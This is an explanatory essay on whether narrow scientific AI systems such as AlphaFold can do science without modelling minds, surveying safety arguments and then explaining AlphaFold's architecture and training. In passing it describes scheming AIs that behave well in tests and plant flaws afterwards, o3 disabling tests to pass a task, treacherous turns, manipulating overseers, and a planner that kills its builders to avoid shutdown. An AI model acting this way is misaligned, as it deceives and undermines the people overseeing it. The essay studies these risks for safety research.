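# Narrow scientific AI systems that make discoveries without modelling minds

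## What does it mean for a scientific AI system to have no model of minds?

Narrow scientific AI systems are programs trained for one kind of scientific task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, proving a theorem or proposing a new crystal. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. A biologist gives it a protein's amino acid sequence, and it returns coordinates for the atoms of the folded chain. These coordinates are accurate if they are close to the real structure, and they do not depend on who is asking.

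Unlike a narrow scientific system, an AI assistant that writes research reports needs some representation of its reader. To write a useful report, it has to allow for what the reader already knows, which claims the reader will doubt and how much detail the reader can take in. Such an assistant runs on a general model, which is a large model that is trained on broad human text and other data and can work in many fields.

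A model of minds is an internal representation of what other agents believe, want or will do, which a system uses to produce its outputs. Psychologists call the corresponding human ability theory of mind. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, credits it with supporting prediction, coordination and manipulation alike, and this overlap makes it a safety issue. If systems without a model of minds can do valuable science, some of the benefits of AI may be available without one of the main ingredients of deception. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, named a proposed system of this sort STEM AI. It would learn only science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would keep it from thinking about people.

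None of these terms assumes that a system has an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the capabilities that matter for evading oversight purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming consciousness. A model of minds, though, is inside the system, and outputs alone are weak evidence that it is absent, because the system may represent its readers in a way that no test has revealed. A claim that a system has no such model therefore has to rest on what went into its training or on an inspection of its internals.

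### What strategic deception requires

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case in *From Hallucination to Scheming* to show that different processes can produce the same false claim. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible guess. It may have mixed evidence but agree with what the user seems to think, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. Only the third is strategic deception, which means causing a false belief because it serves the system's goal. Shi and colleagues treat the first two as behavioural deception, a side effect of training.

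Before they call an output strategic, they ask for functional evidence of an objective, of a representation that misleading the recipient advances it, and of a choice of output made on that basis. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, start from the narrower case of scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals from its developers in order to gain or keep power. Their prerequisites are undesirable objectives, strategic reasoning and situational awareness. Put together, the lists come down to four ingredients:

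- a representation of what an observer believes
- situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train and test it, and who is watching
- a goal that reaches beyond the current answer
- the choice of outputs by their effect on the observer's beliefs

Honest research makes some use of all four. A scientist drafting a paper imagines a sceptical referee and adds the control experiment that the referee will ask for. This requires representing an observer's beliefs, and doing it well improves the paper. Structure prediction needs no such representation, because developers score the program on how closely its coordinates match a measured structure, and neither the input nor the score includes anyone's beliefs.

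Situational awareness is harder to place. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper sceptical of many claims about scheming, bases the concept on a distinction between third-party and first-party understanding. A model can contain many facts about how companies evaluate language models, but it has situational awareness when it can use those facts to behave differently because it is itself being evaluated. An example from Kovařík and colleagues shows why this matters for testing. An evaluator considers it equally likely that a coding assistant is aligned or misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would plant a security flaw in each task independently with a probability of 1%. If the assistant then passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned drop below 1 in 20,000, since 0.99 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.00004. This calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in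 tests and in use. A misaligned assistant that can tell the two apart can pass every test and plant its flaws afterwards, so the passes are no evidence against misalignment.

It is less clear that every strategic deception needs situational awareness. *Lessons from a Chimp* says only that it "may be helpful" to a system that deceives people about its capabilities. Shi and colleagues list CICERO, a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, among the documented cases because it made promises to other players and betrayed them as planned. The game does not obviously require a player to represent its own training. Situational awareness looks essential for deceiving developers but optional for deceiving an opponent or a customer. An AI agent doing ordinary research needs a modest amount of it, because running experiments involves keeping track of its instruments, its budget and its own weak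 points. A program that maps one sequence to one structure does not need to track any of these.

The same split applies to goals that extend beyond the current answer. The summary of Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines schemers as AIs that optimise for reward in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A small lie can achieve its purpose within one conversation, but scheming requires longer-term goals. So does a research programme, where someone might choose today's measurement to get a result in two years. A fixed prediction task doesn't require such goals, because it ends with each output.

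There is a formal test for whether a system chooses its outputs for their effect on beliefs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which a defender is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an attacker sees only whether the defender stands or retreats. The defender's best policy is to stand every time, because the attacker will then hold off. The test of whether the defender intends that result is to consider what it would do if the attacker were going to hold off regardless. In that case the defender would switch to the honest policy and retreat when weak, which shows that it bluffs in order to prevent an attack. The test relies only on behaviour, so it applies to programs as easily as to people.

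The two systems from the beginning give different results on this test. The structure predictor's coordinates stay the same however the biologist's reaction is fixed. But if the reader is guaranteed to understand and accept the research report, an assistant that writes for the reader's understanding can drop half of its explanations, because they were there to cause a belief. Honest writing and bluffing both pass this test. They differ in whether the belief is true and whose purpose it serves, and neither of those is a separate ability that developers could leave out.

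A system without these ingredients can still leave people with false beliefs. Kovařík and colleagues mention weeds that evolve to resemble a crop and so escape weeding, although the plants do not reason about farmers. The four ingredients are those of strategic deception, and a program that lacks them can still give wrong answers.

### Agency is a separate property

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. It divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree and none defined in terms of other minds. Affordances are the range of actions open to the system, goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, and intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Agency is often grouped with social skill, perhaps because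 people have both.

A chess engine is their example of goal-directedness, since it prefers winning to losing. Many engines also plan, by searching through a tree of possible moves and replies. This requires no psychology, because both players see the whole board. Neither can mislead the other about a hidden fact, and an engine can simply assume that the opponent will find the strongest reply. Strictly, that assumption is a prediction of what another agent will do, so the engine has a model of minds of the most minimal kind. But it doesn't represent what the opponent believes, and it would play the same move against a grandmaster or a copy of itself.

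Poker is different because the cards are hidden. A program that bets only on strong hands reveals when its hand is strong, so good play includes bets on weak ones, and a bluff of this kind has the same structure as the defender who always stands. A poker program has to account for what the opponent could be holding, can infer from a bet and is likely to do next. That is a model of minds by any fair reading of the definition, but a tiny one. It covers cards and bets in one game, and contains nothing about engineers, tests or the world in which people play poker. One therefore has to ask whether a system has a model of minds, what that model covers, and whether it could extend to the people who build and supervise the system.

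A system could also model minds without pursuing goals, at least in theory. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how probable an answer is, including answers about how people or deceptive machines will behave, without pursuing any goal of its own. They argue that a system does not have to be an agent to model agents scientifically. Their nearest existing example is a language model that has learned only to match the distribution of human text, which they class as not goal-directed, although most of the text it learned from is about people. They also point out that this classification is fragile, because a developer can use the same model as an agent by writing a goal into the input and carrying out the outputs in a loop.

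They claim that dangerous loss of control needs all three components of agency, and that removing any one would deal with most of the risk. AlphaFold appears to have no model of minds, but it also has no preferred outcome in the world and can only output coordinates. If the claim is right, either of these last two features would remove most of the risk, so AlphaFold's good behaviour cannot show which of the three is responsible. The case for science without models of minds would be much stronger if it included systems with open-ended agency, which set their own subgoals and act over many steps in the world without a fixed list of permitted actions. But such agents usually run on general models, which are trained on a great deal of text about people.

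### Three ways of being narrow

A narrow system is trained for one kind of task and can do little else. People also use "narrow" more loosely for general models that are restricted, either by checks on their outputs or by limits on the questions they receive. These three arrangements support very different conclusions.

| Narrow by | Example | What the restriction limits | Does it support a claim that abilities are missing? |
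|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | AlphaFold, which learned from protein data | What the system could have learned | Yes, though not conclusively |
| Output | A general model that writes formal proofs for a proof checker | Which results people accept | No |
| Use | A general model that a laboratory uses only for chemistry questions | Which questions the model receives | No |

The proof-writing model is a general model that learned from text by and about people, and a proof checker tests its proofs. A proof checker is an automatic checker, a program that accepts or scores a result without human judgement. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses one. When the checker accepts a proof, the mathematician can be confident that the proof did not get through by persuading anybody. This assurance is valuable, but it covers only the proof. The checker does not remove anything the model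 learned from that text, and an accepted proof does not show whether a model without that background could have found it.

Checkers also allow specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Kovařík and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 model, which "solved" a difficult coding task by disabling the tests. Specification gaming requires only a gap between what the checker measures and what the designers wanted, so a system can do it without a theory of anyone's mind.

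Restricting use is weaker still. The chemistry laboratory's model may never produce a manipulative sentence, because its work never calls for one, but the ability remains in the network and a different prompt may bring it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise counts any system based on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, whatever job its owner gives it.

Of the three arrangements, only restricting the training data gives a reason to expect that a system lacks the ability to model minds. A program trained only on sequences and structures has had little from which to build a representation of a reader, and no reward for building one. The restriction must extend to any model the system learned from. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can make a narrow system by distilling it from a general one, and what the large model learned about people could then pass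 to the small one. The data must also be free of people. CICERO does not meet this condition because the one game it is confined to consists of negotiating with others.

Even then, the training problems may carry some trace of human minds. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Thoughts on Human Models* that seemingly independent tasks reveal a little about the human motives behind them, and that even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer. Such a trace is far from a working model of an observer's beliefs, but nobody can say in general how much a capable system could infer from it. Hubinger's proposal therefore combines the choice of training problems with transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a network computes, to check that the system is not thinking about anything outside its science.

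## Why might science without models of people be safer?

STEM AI is one of several proposals for making an advanced AI safer by keeping it from thinking about people. An older one is the "behaviorist genie". The article *Behaviorist genie* on Arbital, a former reference site about AI alignment, defines this as an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie could know everything about metals, cells and machines, and the article's premise is that such knowledge would be enough for some historically important achievements.

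Several dangers seem to depend on a detailed model of some mind. An AI that understands its programmers can manipulate them. If an AI simulates a person closely enough, the simulation might be able to suffer, a possibility that writers on AI safety call mind crime. The article also rules out models of distant superintelligences and alien civilisations, presumably because an AI that predicted such a mind in detail might come under its influence.

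The article describes two ways to build the genie. In one, the AI detects when a problem is becoming a problem about a mind and switches to a permitted model. It would have to detect this every time, even when people only partly affect what it is modelling, which is true of many subjects, from river pollution to infection records. In the other, the designers use only algorithms they understand, rule out self-improvement and approve each new subject by hand. This could become unworkable if the AI tried to open a new subject involving people every second. Arbital concedes that the restriction is very severe and that most other problems of building a safe genie would remain.

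A sceptical commenter below the article finds it hard to imagine an AI that its developers can more or less control until it starts thinking about people. They think such a flaw would be a sign of something deeply wrong, which would cause trouble anyway.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly answers this question. Kumar and Garrabrant assume that the first very capable AI may well be flawed, and ask which mistakes would be worst. They use "human models" to mean models that a system learns from what people say, choose or approve of, as well as models that imitate human thinking. Their standard example is a program that predicts whether a person would approve of a described outcome. Its predictions reflect what looks good to people with limited time and information, which may differ from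 what they would want on reflection.

Even developers with a correct theory of safe AI could make an ordinary programming error, and the system's behaviour would then depend on its knowledge in ways they did not intend. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of an objective with the wrong sign. A puzzle-solving system with this bug would avoid solving puzzles, while a system built to maximise human satisfaction would try to minimise it. Knowledge of people also makes other failures worse. A system with a good psychological model can predict which mistakes its overseers are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook, which helps it hide its activity or break into a computer as much as it helps it lie.

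Kumar and Garrabrant do not present any of this as decisive. They mainly want more engineering work on systems without human models, because in 2019 almost all the practical proposals for safe AI had human judgement built into them. They also think developers should decide early whether to model people, since it is important to do it very well if it is a good idea and best not to do it at all if it is a bad one.

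### The independent audit

The most general argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* is that people can learn more from checking an AI's work if the AI doesn't model people. Suppose developers want a very capable AI to design a new city's transit system. They test it on made-up cities, some of them outlandish, and it returns sensible-looking plans with metrics and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the developers should then use it for the real city depends on whether it models people. A plan that looks good is fairly strong evidence of a good plan if the system doesn't model people, but otherwise it may look good because the system can predict what planners will like.

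A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a system produces 1,000 designs, 100 of them good, and auditors pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. They pass 90 good designs and 90 bad ones, so half of the designs they pass are good. Now suppose a second system produces the same mix but has learned what auditors like, and 60% of its bad designs pass. The auditors still pass 90 good designs, but they also pass 540 bad ones, so only 14% of the designs they pass are good. The second system looks much better to the auditors because its overall pass rate is 63%, compared with 18% for the first.

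The audit's usefulness depends on how much more likely a good design is to pass than a bad one. A good design is nine times as likely to pass in the first case, but only one and a half times as likely in the second. If good and bad designs were equally likely to pass, the audit would be useless. Knowing about people could also improve the designs, since they are meant for human passengers. But in this example, the second system would have to produce 400 good designs, four times as many as before, for half of the designs that pass to be good again.

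According to Kumar and Garrabrant, a system that models people drifts towards what looks good rather than what is good because its developers have only their own judgement to test it with. They have no separate way to measure what people would want on reflection. Similarly, a student who has practised only on past papers may get the same exam score as one who has studied the material, by knowing the exam rather than the subject.

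Leaving out the human model does not completely remove the problem. When developers find a flaw in a test run, they will probably reject the design and debug the system that produced it. If they repeat this until nothing looks wrong, they may end up with a version whose flaws they cannot see, even though no version represented an auditor. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system. Developers might go through a few dozen versions, whereas a system that models its auditors can aim at their approval every time it searches for an answer.

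In science, the argument matters most where people judge a result by reading it. A laboratory can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one, and knowing what biologists like would not make the prediction more accurate. A research proposal or a literature review has no such external standard, or gets one only years later. These are also the tasks where knowing the reader improves the work most.

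### Telling physics from people

Garrabrant came to prefer an argument that does not appear in the 2019 essay. He set it out in February 2021 in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. The essay had described modelling people as close to manipulating them. By 2021 he meant that the two are close from the point of view of an overseer who inspects the system's internals to decide whether it is doing what its developers intended.

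An AI assistant that writes research reports may represent internally that the reader will doubt a particular figure. It may then add a source, or leave the figure out to avoid questions. An overseer who finds this representation learns very little, because it is equally useful for honest writing and for manipulation. In a system that should reason only about physics, the same finding would be cause for alarm. The overseer would not have to work out what the representation was for, because the system should not be representing readers at all.

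Garrabrant was pessimistic about tools for inspecting neural networks. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish superintelligent thinking about physics from thinking about people, but he saw no hope of their separating manipulation from the legitimate use of a human model. He had in mind a check something like mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing by observing another. If a system's internals have almost no mutual information with facts about people, the system is probably not modelling them. However, he did not think mutual information itself was the right measure, and he said nobody had yet invented the concept he needed.

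Shah agreed that overseeing a system gets harder as its permitted work gets closer to manipulation. But he was much more optimistic about oversight, and expected it to be good enough to stop a system that knew something about people from manipulating them. He also thought that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task and less on whether people supply the feedback in training. That gave him a reason to favour AI for physics and engineering over AI for sales and marketing, whatever one thinks of a complete ban on human models.

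Most of the disagreement therefore depends on how good inspection tools will become. If overseers can use them to recognise a system's intentions, it matters much less whether the system models people. But if the tools show only what the system is thinking about, Garrabrant's rule is one of the few that overseers could enforce.

### Hubinger's analysis of STEM AI

Hubinger judges each proposal partly by its outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether people would be happy with a system that really pursued its training objective, and inner alignment is whether training would produce a system that pursues that objective rather than some other one.

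Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails the outer test. The best possible solver of scientific problems would have convergent instrumental goals, subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose. For example, having more computing power and not being switched off would help a system both prove theorems and study proteins. Such goals eventually conflict with what people want, even if the system began with no interest in people. Hubinger still thinks STEM AI could be safe overall if developers could keep this kind of optimisation from arising in practice, and he expects that to be easier when the system has no models of humans.

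The first safeguard is the sandbox, which consists of restricted training problems and transparency tools. Hubinger points out that this is not quite sufficient, because a model that considers only what is in the sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. For instance, a system working on learning algorithms might design a program that learns about whatever data it receives. If somebody ran that program on a database of emails, it could learn about people even though the first system had never considered them. Every inner alignment scheme has trouble extending its guarantees to models that the original model creates. Hubinger considers this problem especially serious for STEM AI, because its safety depends on limiting what the system considers.

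He sees two ways forward. One is to prevent mesa-optimisation, in which the trained network itself searches for whatever best achieves some objective. The other is to allow such searches but make them myopic, so that the system chooses its output by a fixed standard without considering the output's consequences.

A complete ban on optimisation would be awkward for a scientific system. In discussing another proposal, Hubinger doubts that modelling can be separated from optimisation, because a model that can say which action is best probably has to run some kind of optimisation. Much of engineering consists of asking which option is best, for example which catalyst gives the highest yield. Myopia looks like a better fit. A theorem prover can search without restriction for a proof that the checker will accept, and it need not take into account what happens afterwards. Developers would still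 need to verify that a system is myopic, and Hubinger leaves open whether a ban or myopia is the right option.

Hubinger suggests that leaving people out should help with either, because a system that models agents is more likely to become agent-like itself. It is not clear how strong this argument is. Kumar and Garrabrant mention a similar effect in systems that predict human preferences, but expect it to be small. Hubinger also notes a drawback unrelated to accidents, which is that STEM AI could not be used for alignment research.

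### How much does an AI need to know about what people want?

Shah objected to the 2019 essay in a comment when it appeared, and he stood by the objection two years later. He argued that people want very few of the enormous number of ways an AI could behave. Each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities, so it takes 20 bits to pick one behaviour out of about a million. Shah expected the most useful AI systems to be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want has a human model, even if nobody set out to build one. A general rule such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits, which limits how useful a system relying on it can become. He illustrated the difference by comparing Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*.

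Kumar and Garrabrant had already listed part of this among the difficulties of avoiding human models. People, or systems that do not model people, would have to turn each useful task into a precise one before giving it to the AI, and the essay leaves open how they could do so in complex domains. In some sciences, measurements already provide much of that precision. Measured structures determine which of a protein predictor's outputs are right, so the predictor needs no information about biologists' wishes beyond their decision to predict structures. Shah allowed for tools with formal specifications but thought their usefulness would be limited too.

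*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that human information can hinder science, because a model that developers have aligned with people inherits a human point of view and may miss relationships that people have not noticed. Its example is Go, where AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human knowledge, became stronger than AlphaGo, which learned from records of human games. This is good evidence that human examples are not always necessary. It is weaker evidence against Shah, because the rules of Go define exactly what it means to win, and he was worried about tasks for which nobody can write such rules.

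Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge another difficulty, which would remain even if specifications were perfect. Suppose a system without human models solved theorem proving or learned to manufacture things with atomic precision. People would still have to decide what to do with this powerful tool, and nothing in it would steer them towards using it well.

Competition is another problem, because if human models make AI more useful, developers who avoid them will fall behind those who don't. Shah thought the approach made strategic sense only if one developer were far ahead of the others or the world coordinated very strongly. The commenter on Arbital made much the same point about the behaviorist genie, and would have been shocked if people accepted such a loss of performance for safety. Both objections concern AI in general, and are weaker in a field where a narrow system is already the best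 tool.

### Giving up feedback on reasoning

Leaving people out also has a safety drawback. Developers can train a system on its results, for example by rewarding it whenever a proof checker accepts its proof. They can also train it on people's judgements of its reasoning. Results can be quite independent of people, but judgements of reasoning contain a lot of information about the judges, including what they find clear and what they let pass. A developer who wants to keep this information out of the system has to give up most human feedback on how it thinks.

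During the 2021 conversation, Shah came to accept that human feedback on a system's reasoning brings in information about people. He guessed, using made-up figures for illustration, that it might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add perhaps 1% to that in a sales system, which would already contain a lot. On this view, the feedback makes the biggest difference in the systems from which it is most tempting to exclude information about people.

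Without that feedback, a system has to discover for itself how to reason. Garrabrant compared this to running an evolution. The result may work very well but be too alien for anyone to understand, and a dangerous goal could develop in it unnoticed. He argued that this risk differs in kind from the risk of a system that models its overseers, though he did not claim it was smaller. He thought researchers should look into both approaches and had neglected the one that avoids modelling people. He also thought developers could build in some general principles of good decision-making without having the system learn from people directly.

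Shah was not persuaded to put resources into this approach. Comparing complete plans for getting through the development of advanced AI, he thought the one based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant had no plan he thought likely to work, which was partly why he wanted more options.

### Learning about people later

Shah thought the risk depended on how capable the system was. For a system somewhat smarter than people, he mostly accepted the case for STEM AI. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to turn against its developers. To succeed, it has to predict how they will react, which a system that knows nothing about people can't do.

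Shah was much more afraid of a STEM system far beyond that level. If it had goals of some kind, which he thought was at least worth worrying about, more resources would help it achieve them. It would then have a reason to learn about the outside world, including the people in it. A sufficiently capable system could learn about people quickly and then act against them, so its ignorance would keep it safe only until it had a reason to learn. With a system that had learned from human feedback all along, he could at least hope that it was really trying to do what people wanted.

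Garrabrant did not dispute this. He did not intend to rely on such systems forever, since human values have to get into the future somehow at some point. He wanted to use them temporarily to get something that would make the next step safer. As a deliberately silly example, he imagined advanced computers and brain-scanning technology that would let people run a trustworthy process of human deliberation at enormous scale.

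Another participant asked about decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. A system could learn about agents in general without learning anything about humans, and might then assume that someone was running it and attack them. Garrabrant thought such knowledge was already dangerous, though less so than knowledge of people. He also worried that a system might need to reason about agency to do anything very powerful. Shah thought that anyone who takes this approach should also forbid general reasoning about agents. This restriction would be broader than "no models of people" suggests, and would probably exclude parts of game theory and economics.

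### Searching for plans

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, debated a more basic objection with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. Ngo suggested that a system trained to prove theorems could become much better than any mathematician and still have no goals in the outside world. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (Ngo, 2021) starts from the observation that AI had solved several of its "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected.

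Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought it plausible that a superhuman prover of formal theorems could be built without being an agent. If a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would have made that the first priority for research. But he did not think the same reasoning applied to science. A scientist makes up hypotheses about the real world and then looks for an experiment that will distinguish between them. Designing that experiment means choosing actions for their effects, which is planning. Yudkowsky accepted that a system would need less planning if it only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run, but he could not think of a way to save the world with such a system.

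He compared the problem to driving. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Similarly, whatever makes a system good at planning experiments may make it good at planning other things. Ngo replied that it depends on what training rewards. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete in a harsh world and did very little to make them good at science, so their mix of scientific ability and ambition is weak evidence that a system trained mainly on science would have both. He also thought a system was unlikely to develop something like self-awareness without strong pressure in that direction.

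Ngo then proposed a system that would only write plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky answered that a plan is dangerous because of what happens when somebody follows it. If an AI designs DNA sequences for a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends them to a synthesis laboratory itself or a person emails them there. He said a planner that considered only hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer, but if someone described the actual world to it as another hypothetical, it would be dangerous without any change to its internals.

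To remove psychology from the argument, he imagined a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will actually lead to the most paperclips. It has no thoughts about anyone. Yet if its builders would otherwise switch it off, its output may well kill them. The danger comes from the search for effective plans, whatever the subject and whether or not a mind does the searching.

If that is right, leaving out models of people does not make a powerful planner safe. But the time machine has access to the actual consequences of its outputs, including how people will react, whereas a real planner has to predict them. Without a model of people, it will do badly at any plan that depends on deceiving someone or keeping their cooperation. That leaves plans in which human reactions hardly matter, because events move too fast or because nobody understands the plan well enough to object. Shah made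 a related point about systems that only state their plans. Such a plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out do not notice where it leads, so a system would have to be more intelligent to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky also wanted more from an AI than most scientists would. He wanted one that could do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he later wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he saw no way for everyone to retreat to "safe weak problems". A laboratory that wants a new antibiotic does not need its AI to do anything so drastic. Even for his own purpose, Yudkowsky hoped to use a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he considered lethally dangerous, but less so than having it model human psychology in detail.

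## How does a protein-structure predictor work, and does it represent minds?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which biologists write as a string of letters, one per residue. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape takes months or years of laboratory work. By 2021 experimenters had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, a small fraction of the billions of known protein sequences.

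Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how it combines two older approaches. One simulated the physical forces within the protein, which proved too hard even for moderately sized proteins. The other used clues from the protein's evolutionary history.

### Finding contacts in related sequences

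AlphaFold 2 starts from the sequence of one protein. Standard search programs look for related sequences, mostly from other organisms, and line them up in a multiple sequence alignment, where corresponding residues are in the same column. The databases they search include a custom-made one that covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The network can also take in a few measured structures of related proteins, if there are any.

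The alignment helps because residues that touch each other in the folded protein tend to mutate together. The first AlphaFold, from 2018, already made use of this, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains. A made-up alignment of four related proteins shows the idea:

| Protein | Position 10 | Position 24 | Position 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K | L | E |
| B | K | V | E |
| C | E | L | K |
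| D | E | V | K |

K stands for lysine, which has a positive charge, and E for glutamate, which has a negative one. Positions 10 and 60 are far apart along the chain, but they always have opposite charges. A natural explanation is that they are neighbours in the folded protein, where opposite charges attract. A mutation that put two negative charges side by side would weaken the fold, and a second mutation could repair it. Position 24 shows no such pattern. L and V each appear there once with K at position 10 and once with E, so knowing the letter at one position doesn't help predict the letter at the other.

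Four proteins are far too few to rely on. If position 60 had K or E at random, it would be the opposite of position 10 in all four proteins one time in 16. A protein with 256 residues has 32,640 pairs of positions, so about 2,000 pairs could match this well by luck. With 30 proteins, the chance for any one pair drops below one in a billion. This assumes that the proteins vary independently, but related proteins do not, because two that diverged recently share most of their letters by inheritance.

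AlphaFold 2 learned to spot these patterns during training instead of using a fixed formula. Its developers hid or changed random letters in the alignment, and the network had to restore them. To do this well, it had to learn which columns vary together and which similarities come from shared ancestry.

### From pairs of residues to atoms

The network revises two tables of numbers over 48 successive blocks. One table represents the alignment. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues and accumulates information about their relative positions.

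The network uses multiplication to pass information from the alignment to the pair table. For each protein in the alignment, it multiplies the numbers at one position by those at another, then adds up the products. In the example above, suppose K and L count as +1 and E and V as −1. The product for positions 10 and 60 is −1 in every protein, for a total of −4. The products for positions 10 and 24 are +1, −1, −1 and +1, which add up to zero. The real network learns its own codes and uses many numbers for each letter, but a total far from zero also suggests that two positions are related.

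The entries in the pair table also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 ångströms from C. A and C can then be at most 11 ångströms apart, so a table that put them 20 ångströms apart would describe an impossible structure. AlphaFold 2 therefore uses triangle updates, which revise the entry for each pair using the entries that connect both residues to a third one. The designers chose which entries exchange information, and training determined what the network does with that information. The pair table also influences how the network processes the alignment in the next block.

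A structure module then turns the result into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece that floats freely. All the pieces start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves and rotates them in several rounds. The chain may break during these rounds, which lets the module correct one region without moving the others. The module also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. Finally, a conventional physics program repairs bonds with impossible geometry, though this does not make the prediction more accurate.

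The network then takes its own output as an additional input and runs again, which the developers call recycling. To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks while leaving the main network unchanged. Four passes produced 192 intermediate structures. For a protein called LmrP, the network reached the final structure within the first few layers. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the pieces through almost all of its layers.

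### What training rewards

Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. AlphaFold 2's main loss compares the predicted structure with a measured one. It aligns the two so that one residue matches exactly in position and orientation, then measures how far each atom is from its correct position. It repeats this for every residue and caps how much any single error can count. Matching orientation is necessary to distinguish a structure from its mirror image, because the distances between atoms are the same in both.

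Smaller terms in the loss penalize errors in predicting the hidden letters in the alignment and the distances between residues, as well as violations of basic chemistry. Another term trains the confidence score. For each residue, the network predicts on a scale from 0 to 100 how well the local distances will agree with a measured structure. Jumper and colleagues checked this score on 10,795 protein chains that were not in the training data. Its correlation with the actual accuracy was 0.76, and a score of 90 corresponded to an accuracy of about 89 on average.

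The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had built up over decades. DeepMind used those released by the end of April 2018. It also trained a first version of the network, used it to predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences, and then trained the final version on a mixture of measured and predicted structures. The finished network is small by current standards. *Efficient AlphaFold2 Training using Parallel Evoformer and Branch Parallelism* (2022) reports 93 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and *ScaleFold* (2024) reports 97 million.

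Its best-known result comes from CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. This measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. On a larger set of newer structures, none with a close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, so the system's accuracy was not limited to the CASP14 targets.

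### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 2 predicts only protein structures. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to proteins bound to DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2 uses a module that moves pieces shaped like amino acids, which is awkward for a drug molecule, so Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs replaced it with a diffusion module that works on the coordinates of individual atoms.

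The developers train the module by shifting the atoms of a measured structure by random amounts and having it recover the original positions. It has to learn local chemistry, such as the angles between neighbouring bonds, to correct small shifts, and the overall arrangement to correct large ones. To make a prediction, the module starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step, so different random starts can give different structures. This approach made much of AlphaFold 2's special machinery for rotations and bond geometry unnecessary.

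AlphaFold 3 also relies less on the alignment. Only four small blocks process it, and after that all the information passes through the pair table, which has 48 blocks of its own. Diffusion produces sharp local detail even where the network is uncertain, so the model can predict structure in regions where the real protein has none. The developers reduced this error by adding predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data.

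### Where could a model of minds come from?

The main evidence that AlphaFold has no model of minds is how it was trained. It was trained on protein sequences and structures. Its inputs do not include who solved a structure or why, and it outputs only coordinates and estimates of their error. The predicted structures in its training data came from earlier versions of AlphaFold, not from a general model whose outputs might have carried information about people.

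The loss gives the network no reason to represent a reader either. The confidence score is meant to tell people how far to trust a prediction, and DeepMind trained it on the prediction's actual error. If DeepMind had instead trained it on whether biologists went on to use the prediction, that training would have rewarded the network for learning what biologists find convincing. This would be much more worrying, even though the score would look the same on the screen.

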